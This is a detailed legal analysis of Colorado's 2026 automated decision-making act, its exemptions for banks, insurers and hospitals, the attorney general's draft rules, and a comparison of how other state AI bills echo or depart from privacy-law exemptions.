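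The applicant can reply that the privacy act's exemptions limit only the privacy act, and that the AI act creates its own right and expressly covers lending. The words "consistent with" may refer only to procedure, such as deadlines and proof of identity. The August draft of the rules supports this reading. Rule 1.4 provides that statutes mentioned in the AI act do not apply "except to the extent explicitly stated", and rule 7.4, which requires deployers to correct data, does not exempt banks.

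If none of the privacy act's exceptions applied to this right, the legislature would have had no reason to switch any of them off, which counts against the applicant. The legislature may only have wanted to remove doubt about job applicants, but a bank would at least have an arguable case for refusing. The think tank FPF (2026) had already told the department that the two laws were in tension over consumer rights and asked it to streamline them. An applicant who lost the argument could still raise the error in a human review, because the reviewer must consider relevant evidence.

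### Hospital notices without definitions or an enforcer

The hospital clause has a different drafting problem. It exempts covered entities from section 1701, which contains the act's definitions, and section 1706, which contains its enforcement rules. But it also requires hospitals to give notices about a "covered ADMT", a "consequential decision" and "meaningful human review", all of which section 1701 defines.

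A court would probably apply the definitions anyway, at least to the notice on financial assistance, which begins "notwithstanding subsection (3)(a)". The general notice on advanced technologies does not begin that way, but "covered ADMT" has no ordinary meaning that a court could use instead.

"Meaningful human review" is more open to argument. Under section 1701 the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision and consider the primary evidence, so a hospital can't easily claim that a clerk's quick look at the file was enough. But the hospital may not have to offer a review, because section 1705, which creates the right to one, doesn't apply to it. The notice only has to explain how to request a review "where applicable", for example where Colorado's law on discounted hospital care provides one.

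The attorney general could probably still act against a hospital that gave no notice. Another part of the bill adds any violation of the act to the list of deceptive trade practices in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and the hospital clause leaves that provision in force. But the 60-day period for fixing violations and the attorney general's exclusive authority are both in section 1706, so a hospital might have no right to that period, and a district attorney might also claim power to enforce the notice duties. Section 1709, which still applies to hospitals, denies patients any new right to sue.

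The Colorado Department of Law's statement places the state's 2026 chatbot act at section 6-1-1708 too, so citations to that section may refer to either law.

### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general's department proposed rules on 11 August 2026. Its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 23 September as the deadline for a revised draft and 26 October as the date of a public hearing. The revised draft came out on 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The department does not appear to have published final rules by late November.

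The August draft restored part of what the legislature had removed. It required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" was not specific enough. If a risk score was one of the reasons, the deployer had to disclose the score. If the software had made an inference, such as how likely someone was to repay a debt, the deployer had to identify the inference and the data behind it.

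Rule 6.7 of that draft set a lighter notice standard for lenders. An ECOA or FCRA notice was enough if it also explained how to get information about the software and how borrowers could use their rights. The notice did not have to describe the software's role, although the statute seems to require this even of lenders. A refused borrower could learn the software's name and developer, but not whether the software decided the application or merely advised an employee. The lenders' trade group AFSA (2026) welcomed the standard. If it survives, it will restore a small part of the advantage that banks lost with their exemption, and it will also benefit payday lenders.

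The August draft extended the same treatment to employers and landlords that send FCRA notices. In one example, an employer's software uses consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The other 77 receive FCRA notices, and the employer need not send a separate disclosure if those notices include the extra information. The draft included worked examples for education, housing, finance, insurance and employment, but none for health care, where the hospital exemption leaves few decisions to illustrate.

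The August draft made the deployer prove that a human review was not commercially reasonable. It presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as a refusal to renew a tenant's lease. A refused credit applicant fared worse. In another of the draft's examples, a shop's software rejects a customer for a store credit card because of a low credit score, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly without having to look at the underlying evidence. This seems to conflict with the statute, which defines a meaningful review as one that considers relevant, available primary evidence. The Denver applicant might therefore get only a check that the scoring software ran as intended.

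Crenshaw's comments show that the October draft kept several of the stricter provisions. Under the draft, deployers must name each source of personal data and disclose the software's final score to a person who asks for their data. The draft also presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the decision was consistent with that output. A bank could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the loan officer independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption treats agreement with the software as proof of its influence.

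At the October hearing, business groups, including banking groups, objected to conflicts with existing laws and to the short time before the start date, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

The department's authority for some of the rules is also uncertain. The legislature meant certain rule-making powers to begin as soon as the governor signed the act, but for section 1706 it listed subsection (6), which concerns joining parties to lawsuits. The general rule-making power is in subsection (5), so it appears to start only on 1 January 2027. This looks like a numbering mistake and may explain why the department also relied on the 2024 act. The powers to make rules on disclosures and consumer rights did begin in May, so the apparent mistake mainly affects rules on other subjects, such as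 the presumption about material influence.

The October draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. According to Crenshaw, the department promised in its cover letter to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A bank that sends its old ECOA letter unchanged in February 2027 would break the act, but the attorney general might not pursue it.

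## Exclusions by definition, size and type of use

Colorado's 2026 AI act has special clauses for insurers and hospitals but none that exempts banks. Even so, a refused borrower has rights under the act only if the bank's scoring software meets three definitions. The software must be "automated decision-making technology", the decision must be "consequential", and the software's output must "materially influence" that decision. If any definition is not met, the act imposes no duties on the bank. The same test applies to landlords, employers and every other industry, so a chart of exempt industries would not show these exclusions.

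### Technologies outside the act

The Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly, as technology that processes personal data and generates output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It excluded 14 technologies by name. Most of them, such as firewalls, spell-checkers and web hosting, are unlikely to be used to make decisions about individuals.

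The exclusions for calculators, databases and spreadsheets matter more. The act excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning, but it sets no condition for calculators or databases. A lender's debt-to-income calculator can decide a loan application by itself, and a landlord's database can return only the applicants who earn three times the rent. The literal text of the list excludes both. A court might look at what a product does instead of what its seller calls it, since otherwise any scoring system could pass as a database. But the condition on spreadsheets suggests that legislators would have limited the other two entries if they had wanted to.

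Business groups want a further exclusion for tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to confirm that the law does not cover these tools because they involve no discretion, though the statutory definition does not mention discretion. Under this proposal, a lender could refuse everyone with a credit score below 620 without telling them about the software, even though a statistical model produced the score.

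One clause excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. Another excludes uses in which the system presents information to a person and produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

A summary can still determine the outcome of a decision. Suppose software summarises a rental application but leaves out a letter explaining a missed payment, and the landlord rejects the applicant without reading the original. The exclusion probably applies because the software did not score the applicant. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposed to treat any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the technology reaches as an inference. On that definition, a summary listing three late payments would stay outside the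 act, while one calling the applicant unreliable would arguably fall within it.

### Decisions outside the act

Routine scheduling, customer service triage and student support are excluded from "consequential decision" only if they do not materially influence a covered decision, so these exclusions merely repeat the main test. The exclusions for fraud prevention and advertising have no such condition and apply however much the software affects the person.

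The fraud clause excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, including identity verification. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft used the closure of a checking account as an example of a decision that a bank must explain. If the bank's software closes the account because it predicts overdrafts, the customer is entitled to an explanation and can ask for a review, but probably gets neither if the software wrongly suspects fraud. ECOA does not require an explanation either, because a checking account is not credit.

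Explaining fraud controls could teach criminals how to avoid them, but section 1704(7) already allows firms to withhold information that would compromise a legally required fraud programme. That rule would have protected the programme's methods while still giving the customer a chance to correct a mistaken identity.

The advertising clause excludes advertising, marketing, search and "differentiated product recommendations". A bank's software might choose who sees an offer for a low-interest card, or recommend a costlier card to some visitors. People who never see the better offer have nothing to appeal, because nobody has refused them. The line between a recommendation and a pricing decision is uncertain, since the act covers some decisions about different prices. Discrimination law still applies to all these uses, and section 1707(9) provides that using ADMT is no defence under that law.

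The act's list of covered subjects includes employment only where the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If a delivery app's software closes a driver's account, the driver has a right to an explanation under the act if the law treats them as an employee, but not if they are an independent contractor.

The AI act's fraud exclusion resembles an earlier provision in Colorado's privacy act, which lets companies use data to prevent fraud and identity theft. The privacy act gives residents a right to opt out of targeted advertising, while the AI act excludes that use. Neither act covers targeted advertising by banks, because the privacy act exempts financial institutions and the AI act excludes advertising.

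### When an output materially influences a decision

Under the 2026 act, an output materially influences a decision if it is a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. The act lists constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending as ways an output can do this. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The 2024 act's test was whether the system was a "substantial factor". The Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) required only that such a factor be "capable of altering" the outcome. The 2026 wording requires an actual effect, which is much harder to show. A refused applicant may be able to prove that a landlord had a score, but can rarely prove what the landlord would have done without it.

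In August the attorney general's department offered two meanings of "de minimis" and asked the public to choose. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, even if other factors counted for more. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, which could be the case when other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

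If a landlord gives a screening score a fifth of the weight and bases the rest of the decision on income, references and rental history, the score would be covered under Standard 1 but might well not be under Standard 2. Fisher Phillips warned in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that the choice of standard would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were regulated at all. According to Crenshaw, the October draft adopted Standard 2, which the Chamber supported. The word "substantial" has therefore returned with a stricter meaning than in 2024, and fewer tools qualify.

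The rules' presumption that a reviewed output influenced the decision makes it harder for a use to be excluded. According to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, the version that the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 keeps this presumption, though the rules are not yet final. Staney also treats a court order in xAI's lawsuit as suspending enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

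Evidence that can rebut the presumption includes a decision that went against the output, and proof that the decision-maker had the time, authority and expertise for an independent review. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees an AI score for each. The score is presumed to have influenced the choice, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review.

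California's regulations don't cover software if a qualified person reviews its output and can change the result. A manager who does this may be outside the rules in both states, but Colorado also requires a record of the review. A tool used to help with a decision is therefore more likely to be covered in Colorado.

### The recruiter who reads ten files

An employer receives 300 applications for one job. Software ranks them by predicted fit, and the recruiter opens the first ten files, interviews four people and hires one. The applicant ranked 140th receives a rejection.

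The exclusion for summarising and organising tools would cover software that sorted the files by date of arrival. The employer could argue that its software also only organised the files, but a ranking by predicted fit is a judgement about each applicant, and the act lists rankings both as an output of ADMT and as a way of influencing a decision.

The employer could also argue that nobody decided anything about number 140, whose score the recruiter never read. The August draft addressed this by extending its presumption to outputs that constrain a set of options or that are "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker". The parts of the adopted rule that Staney quotes refer to outputs the deployer "reviewed", which fits this case less well. Even without the presumption, the statute probably covers number 140, because the ranking constrained the recruiter's choice to ten people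 and an adverse outcome includes a decision that denies someone selection for an opportunity.

Because no person read the application, the employer has little chance of rebutting that unless something else ruled the applicant out, such as a missing professional licence. Crenshaw reports that the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as a rebuttal. The employer would have to show that it applied the cut-off and did not discover the missing licence afterwards.

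The candidate ranked fourth, whom the recruiter interviewed and rejected, may have weaker rights than the candidate ranked 140th. A careful interview is evidence that the software did not decide the outcome, so the employer may have no duties to this candidate under the act. This makes sense if the act is meant to protect people judged only by software.

According to Staney, the employer must send applicant number 140 a disclosure within 30 days, answer a request for more information within 15 days, confirm a request for human review within 10 days, and complete that review within 45 days. AI may not assist in the review. About 290 applicants are in the same position, so the employer would probably argue that a human review for each is not commercially reasonable.

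If a staffing agency ranks the applicants and sends the employer ten names without scores, it is less clear which of the two should owe the disclosure. The August notice included this question. The answer matters to applicants because the agency may be the only firm they have dealt with.

### The landlord who asks a chatbot

A landlord with one apartment pastes three rental applications into a general chatbot and asks which applicant is most likely to pay on time. The chatbot recommends the second, and the landlord refuses the other two.

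The act excludes a tool that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to provide information, recommendations or other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy forbids using its content in such decisions. If the chatbot's policy contains no such ban, the exclusion does not apply, and the landlord has used ADMT to make a decision about housing.

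If the policy does contain the ban, the result depends on whose intention counts. The clause refers to use "intended by a person", and the landlord is a person who intended to use the chatbot to choose a tenant, so the exclusion should not apply. The chatbot's supplier would reply that the words "advertised" and "marketed" suggest the clause is about how the product is sold, and that one customer's misuse cannot change what the product is.

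The landlord's intention is the better test. On the supplier's reading, applicants would lose their rights exactly when a customer broke the ban in the policy, and their ability to ask for a review would depend on a contract they had never seen. If the legislature had meant the supplier's intention, it could have written "developer", a term it defined, instead of "person". The supplier would lose little if the landlord's intention counted, because a developer owes documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the tool for such decisions.

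The landlord would then owe the applicants a notice before using the chatbot, a disclosure after refusing them and a chance to correct wrong data. The applicants could correct a misread income but not the prediction, since section 1705 excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. If the landlord had asked only for a table of incomes and move-in dates, the exclusion for summaries would probably have applied. But the applicants are unlikely to find out that the landlord used the chatbot, because the only record is in the landlord's chat history.

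### Small firms

Colorado's 2024 act excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from running a risk management programme, doing their own impact assessments and publishing a statement about their systems. The exemption applied only if the firm did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had provided. Exempt firms still had to tell people about the system, give reasons for a refusal and offer an appeal.

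The 2026 act has no clause on firm size. This matters less because the legislature also removed the programmes and assessments from which small firms had been excused. Small firms already had most of the remaining duties under the 2024 act. A landlord with one flat and a bank with a thousand branches therefore owe a refused applicant much the same notice, though a small landlord may more easily argue that human review is not commercially reasonable.

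### Laws for the largest AI developers

Other state laws use size to define whom they regulate. They apply to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models trained with the most computing power, and aim to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every developer of such a model has some duties, including reporting serious safety incidents. Stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, due to start on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, though the legislature first passed a version based on the cost of training. Illinois has a frontier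 law that applies only to the largest developers.

These thresholds serve a different purpose from a sector exemption, which rests on the claim that another law already covers the firm. No equivalent federal safety law covers a start-up below $500 million. Legislators left it out because they judged that its models posed less danger or that it could not afford to comply. Whether that leaves people unprotected depends on whether the technology allows a smaller developer to cause the same harm. As training becomes more efficient, a model below 10^26 operations may become as dangerous as one above it is today.

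A developer that grows past $500 million takes on the heavier duties without new legislation, while a bank with an entity-level exemption stays exempt however large it becomes. California's thresholds do not depend on industry, so a bank that trained a frontier model would have to comply.

### What carried over from privacy law

Most comprehensive privacy laws have size thresholds, usually based on the number of people whose data a business holds. Colorado's privacy act applies to a business that handles the data of 100,000 residents a year, or of 25,000 if it earns revenue from selling personal data. California's applies to a business that has annual revenue above roughly $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan's estimate for 2027), handles the data of 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

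These thresholds make some sense for privacy, where a company with more records can expose more people. They suit rules on automated decisions less well, because a landlord with 40 apartments holds little data, but its refusal matters as much to the applicant as one from a national chain. California's automated-decision rules use the privacy thresholds, but Colorado's separate act does not.

The table compares Colorado's two acts on the exclusions that do not depend on being a bank, insurer or hospital.

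| | Colorado privacy act | Colorado AI act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | Outside, below the thresholds | Covered |
| Employees and job applicants | Outside | Covered |
| Non-profits | Covered | Covered |
| Public bodies | Data they hold largely exempt | Probably covered |
| Fraud prevention | Permitted despite the act's limits | Outside |
| Targeted advertising | Residents can opt out | Outside |

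The reversal on employees is the most significant for individuals. The legislature expressly added employees and job applicants to the AI act's definition of a consumer. Copying the privacy act's definition would have left hiring outside the AI act.

The prediction cannot be tested on non-profits in Colorado, because the state's privacy act already covered them. An AI law in one of the many states whose privacy laws exempt non-profits would be a better test.

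The act is less explicit about whether public bodies can be deployers. It defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which does not naturally describe a county benefits office. But the act covers decisions on public benefits, and its clause on student records refers to a school district's complaint process, which both suggest that public bodies can be deployers. If a court held that they cannot, a family denied benefits through a county's software might have rights only against a private contractor that ran it.

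## Which state AI bills copied the privacy exemptions and which did not

The exemptions in Colorado's two AI acts differ from those in the state's privacy act and from each other, but both acts come from a single legislature. The main laws and bills from 2024 to 2026 that regulate automated decisions about individuals outside a privacy law come from Colorado, Texas, Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California. Minnesota's profiling right and California's ADMT regulations are not evidence for or against the prediction, because a rule inside a privacy law automatically takes on that law's exemptions.

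### Connecticut's bill as the model for Colorado's act

No published study appears to have measured how much wording state AI bills share. The evidence of copying therefore comes from comparing the texts, which can reveal a borrowed clause but not how common borrowing is.

The best-documented case starts with Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024, sponsored by Senator James Maroney, which Rice and colleagues report was the model for Colorado's 2024 act. Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), a committee version of the bill, has one exemption for a regulated industry. It applies "insofar as" a firm develops or uses an AI system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, and does so in accordance with federal law. Colorado's bill, as introduced in April 2024, also had a single industry clause, on the same subject and with the same condition.

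Both states also excused a deployer from some duties if it had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and did not train the system on its own data. *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation*, from CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, objected that hiring software needs tuning with the employer's own data, so a small employer that used it would probably lose the exemption.

The bills also let a firm escape liability if it followed a recognised risk management framework, found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and fixed it. Connecticut's committee text let banks and insurers use a framework chosen by the state's banking or insurance commissioner. Colorado's act did not, and gave the two industries conditional exemptions instead. Connecticut's approach is less likely to leave a gap, because a bank with an approved framework still owed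 every duty in the bill to a borrower it refused.

Connecticut's privacy act at the time exempted financial institutions and HIPAA entities as organisations. The committee text of SB 2 exempted neither, although the bill covered decisions on lending, insurance and health care. Colorado's sponsors borrowed the Connecticut draft, which lacked those exemptions, and Colorado legislators added their own within weeks.

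Maroney also helped lead the multistate working group of AI policymakers, so sponsors in other states would have had easy access to the Connecticut text. Some of its wording, or Colorado's version of it, appears in later bills. Colorado's act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" a person or group. The same words appear in Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) and in a 2025 Maroney amendment, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

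Virginia's list of excluded technologies also followed Colorado's closely. Both left out calculators, databases, spreadsheets, AI-enabled video games, chatbots with an acceptable use policy, and anti-fraud tools that do not use facial recognition. Colorado excluded these technologies only if they did not make, or substantially influence, a consequential decision. Virginia's text dropped that condition, so a lender could have argued that a calculator was outside the bill even if it decided the loan.

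### Connecticut's bills of 2024 and 2025

The Connecticut Senate amended SB 2 on 17 April 2024. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) lists the changes, which included giving the attorney general sole power to enforce the bill and widening the FDA exemption to cover general-purpose models and research for FDA applications. None of the listed changes exempts banks, insurers or hospitals. Connecticut Public (2024) reports that the Senate passed the bill a week later by 24 votes to 12, although Governor Ned Lamont objected that it was premature and preferred a federal or multistate effort. The bill did not become law.

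Maroney's next version, in 2025, initially imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers, deployers and "integrators", according to an April analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. On 14 May the Senate replaced most of the bill's duties with disclosure rules and rights for people after an adverse decision. According to CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025), the amendment also removed every exemption except the one for HIPAA.

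*OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2025) describes what remained of Connecticut's bill. The bill exempted HIPAA covered entities, their business associates and anyone carrying out a federal contract, though CBIA's summary omits the last exemption. A refused borrower would have received the principal reasons and a chance to correct wrong data, but could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect data. Covered decisions included consumer credit, employment and housing but not insurance or health care, so an insurer could have refused a policy without any obligation under the bill, even though insurers had no exemption.

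This bill's treatment of banks is unusually good evidence of a deliberate choice, because the same document also amended the privacy act. The Connecticut General Assembly (2025) amendment replaced the general GLBA exemption with a list of exempt organisations that named banks, credit unions and insurers. Senators voted on one text that exempted banks from the privacy act by name and applied the AI rules to their consumer loans, so they can hardly have overlooked the privacy exemption.

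The AI clause exempted HIPAA "covered entities or business associates", the same terms the privacy act used, from all the disclosure rules. A nurse rejected by a hospital's screening software would have had none of the rights that the bill offered a teller rejected by a bank. A technology company with one hospital customer could have claimed the exemption for all its business, as it can under entity-level privacy laws.

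Another 2025 Connecticut amendment proposed a narrower exemption. It covered HIPAA health-care providers, and business associates acting for them, only if the provider ran a risk management programme for its AI systems that specifically addressed safety and unlawful discrimination. The version the Senate passed had no such condition. SB 2 failed again, but the change to the privacy act became law that June in a different bill.

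### Virginia's vetoed bill

Virginia came closest to copying the exemptions from its privacy law into an AI bill. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) reports that the legislature passed House Bill 2094 on 20 February 2025 and that the bill has many similarities to Colorado's act. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system before using it. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April (Plural Policy legislative tracker, 2025).

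Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* lists exemptions for financial institutions under state or federal oversight, insurers regulated by the State Corporation Commission, HIPAA covered entities, telehealth providers and, with limits, federal contractors. Virginia's privacy act exempts GLBA financial institutions and HIPAA entities as whole organisations, so the bill and the act both favoured finance, insurance and health care.

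Despite this match, Virginia's sponsors could have taken the list from either the privacy act or Colorado's 2024 AI act, which had already singled out banks, insurers and covered entities. The Virginia bill follows the Colorado act's wording elsewhere. Its clause for federal contractors also points towards Colorado, whose act had one for some federal contracts, but this does not settle where the three industry clauses came from.

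The bill's definition of a consumer is better evidence of borrowing from privacy law. It covered a resident "acting only in an individual or household context" and left out anyone acting in a commercial or employment context, as comprehensive privacy laws outside California typically do. The law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out that this definition fits badly in a bill that listed "access to employment" among its covered decisions. A job applicant is arguably acting in an employment context, so an employer could have argued that the bill did not protect applicants. But that reading would have left the words "access to employment" with almost no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. Colorado's 2026 act prevented the problem by expressly including job applicants in its definition.

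Virginia's bill also excluded public bodies, because its definition of "person" did not include any government or political subdivision. Virginia's privacy act exempts them too. Faegre Drinker reports that the state was preparing a separate bill for public bodies, which could have protected people refused by a public agency, so the exclusion would not necessarily have left a lasting gap.

Even where no exemption applied, the bill covered fewer decisions than Colorado's act. Software counted as a substantial factor only if its output was the "principal basis" of the decision, which the bill defined as use without human review or without meaningful consideration by a person. A landlord who seriously considered both an application and its score would have had no duties to the applicant under the bill.

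### Laws that cover only employers

Connecticut finally passed an AI law in 2026, and its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. Governor Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May according to LexBlog (2026), or on 29 May according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires an employer to give written notice before software substantially influences a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone. The notice must name the software and explain its purpose, the kinds of personal data it uses, where the data come from and how the software will assess them. These duties apply to software an employer deploys on or after 1 October 2027.

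The employment sections have no exemption for banks, insurers, hospitals or small firms. They take their definition of personal data from the state's privacy act, so the drafters knew of that act but did not copy its list of exempt organisations. LexBlog notes that Lamont also signed a companion bill, SB 4, which amends the privacy act.

The Connecticut employment sections do have exclusions by use, for decisions made "with respect to" workplace safety, scheduling or productivity monitoring. If a warehouse dismisses a worker because software rated them as slow, the employer could argue that the decision concerned productivity monitoring. The worker has a good reply, since the act expressly covers discharge decisions, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

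The duties are also lighter than those in SB 2. Holland & Knight notes that the act requires disclosure but not risk assessments. It gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation, correction or appeal. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. The act also amends Connecticut's employment discrimination law so that an employer cannot cite its use of the software as a defence to a complaint, though the commission or court may consider evidence that the employer tested the software for bias.

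A second Connecticut bill, the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), would have required more, including notice before an employer collected data for such software. The notice would have had to state, among other things, how long the employer would keep the data and who would see them (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026). A labour committee approved the bill in April.

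*Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*, from the CHRO Association, lists Illinois among the states that regulated AI in employment before Connecticut. House Bill 3773, passed in 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, and it must give notice that it uses AI for these purposes. The Human Rights Act covers public employers and nearly all private ones, however small, and it treats banks and hospitals like any other employer.

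California also ended up with a law about workers, SB 947, which amends the Labor Code on automated discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. WilmerHale mentions no industry exemption in the law. A broader 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have banned algorithmic discrimination but never became law. Two other California bills from 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a framework for auditing AI systems but do not give individuals rights over decisions.

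### The texts compared

The table compares nine texts. "Covered" means the text has no exemption for that kind of body, though people may still lack rights if the text does not cover the decision. The last column gives the state's privacy law at the time of the bill or act.

| Law or bill | Banks | Insurers | Health-care bodies | Small firms | Public bodies | Kind of industry clause | Privacy law in the same state |
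|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado act, 2024 | Exempt if examined under equivalent rules | Exempt if subject to the insurance algorithm statute | Covered, with narrow exceptions | Excused from some duties | Unclear | Mostly conditional | Banks and insurers exempt; patient data exempt |
| Colorado act, 2026 | Covered | Exempt for insurance, on the same condition | HIPAA entities mostly exempt, except as employers | Covered | Probably covered | Conditional for insurers; entity-level for health | Same as in 2024 |
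| Texas ban, 2025 | Exempt if they obey all banking laws | Exempt for insurance services, on a condition | Covered | Covered | Separate duties | Conditional | Banks, insurers and HIPAA entities exempt |
| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 (vetoed) | Exempt if regulated | Exempt if state-regulated | HIPAA entities and telehealth providers exempt | No threshold in the definition of deployer | Outside by definition | Conditional for finance; entity-level for health | Banks, insurers and HIPAA entities exempt |
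| Connecticut SB 2, 2024 (committee text) | Covered, with a special defence | Covered, with a special defence | Covered, except FDA-approved systems | Excused from some duties in the Senate version | Unclear | Product exemption only | Banks, insurers and HIPAA entities exempt |
| Connecticut SB 2, 2025 (Senate text) | Covered | Insurance decisions outside | HIPAA entities exempt | Covered | Decisions on public services covered | Entity-level for health; definitional for insurance | Banks, insurers and HIPAA entities exempt |
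| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Covered as employers | Covered as employers | Covered as employers | Covered | Unclear | None | Named banks and insurers, and HIPAA entities, exempt |
| Illinois HB 3773, 2024 | Covered as employers | Covered as employers | Covered as employers | Covered | Covered as employers | None | No comprehensive privacy law |
| California SB 947, 2026 | Covered as employers | Covered as employers | Covered as employers | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Financial and patient data exempt |

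The state AI bills vary in how they treat public bodies, although Foley's chart lists at least a partial exemption for them in all five states with a privacy law. Connecticut already had separate AI duties for its own agencies (Chen 2024), so they would still be subject to some AI rules if its bill excluded them.

None of the texts in the table used the usual privacy threshold, which is the number of people whose data a business holds. In the two that favoured small firms, the threshold was the number of employees. Rice and colleagues report Maroney's explanation that small businesses have limited resources and often buy ready-made products such as hiring tools. They also note a problem with this reasoning, because the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 for using ready-made AI without adequate testing. California's AB 2930 would have excused a deployer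 from impact assessments only if it had fewer than 25 employees and its tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year. That test fits the purpose better than a headcount alone, because a firm of ten people can screen tenants for thousands of homes.

### Scoring the sector version

Six of the texts cover decisions across the economy, and checking three industries in each gives 18 comparisons. In the score below, an industry counts as exempt if an ordinary regulated firm's main business is exempt without any further test. An industry goes in the middle column if it must meet a demanding test to be exempt, or is exempt only for some uses.

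| Industry | Left out | Left out in part or on a further test | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Insurers | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Health-care bodies | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The prediction works well for insurers, since only the committee text of Connecticut's SB 2 covered their main business without any exclusion. It works moderately well for health-care bodies and poorly for banks, the industry that state privacy laws most consistently favour. Only Virginia's bill, which the governor vetoed, exempted banks outright.

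The exemptions were also selective. A match with privacy law would mean little if legislators had exempted everyone. No text exempted landlords, retailers or payday lenders as such. Some exempted federal contractors, a group that privacy laws do not usually single out. The sector version therefore has some predictive value, but mainly for insurers.

Including the three employment laws, none of which exempts any industry, lowers the score to nine of 27. This is a fair test of whether legislatures habitually exempt these industries, but a less fair test of whether they exempt lending, insurance and treatment decisions, which hiring laws don't cover anyway.

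### Scoring the form version

In 12 of the 18 comparisons, a clause or definition fully or partly excludes an industry. Only two of the 12 use the same kind of clause as the state's privacy law. Both are exemptions for HIPAA entities, in Virginia's bill and Connecticut's 2025 bill. HIPAA already defines the organisations it covers, which may explain why drafters copy this clause more readily.

Virginia's exemptions for banks and insurers depended on regulation, but nearly every bank and insurer is regulated, so the exemptions would have worked much like entity-level ones. The same is true of the insurer clause in Colorado's 2024 act. A more generous count, based on practical effect, would include these three, for a total of five of twelve.

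None of the twelve exemptions is data-level, so in the texts that covered banks, legislators did not then remove consumer lending by excluding GLBA data.

### Scoring the state version

Only four states have both a comprehensive privacy law and an AI bill or law that covers decisions across the economy. Virginia's privacy act and AI bill both favoured banks, insurers and hospitals. Texas's AI text only partly matches its privacy exemptions, because it exempts banks and insurers conditionally and does not exempt hospitals. The AI texts in Colorado and Connecticut do not match those states' privacy exemptions.

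The exemptions in Connecticut's AI bill did not follow those in its privacy act. The privacy act exempted financial institutions and HIPAA entities throughout 2024 and 2025, while the AI bill went from exempting neither, to a version with several exemptions, to a version with one for HIPAA entities. The privacy exemptions stayed in place during that period, so they cannot explain the changes in the AI bill. By the time the 2026 AI law passed, the privacy act had narrowed its exemption for finance but kept the one for hospitals. The AI law exempts neither.

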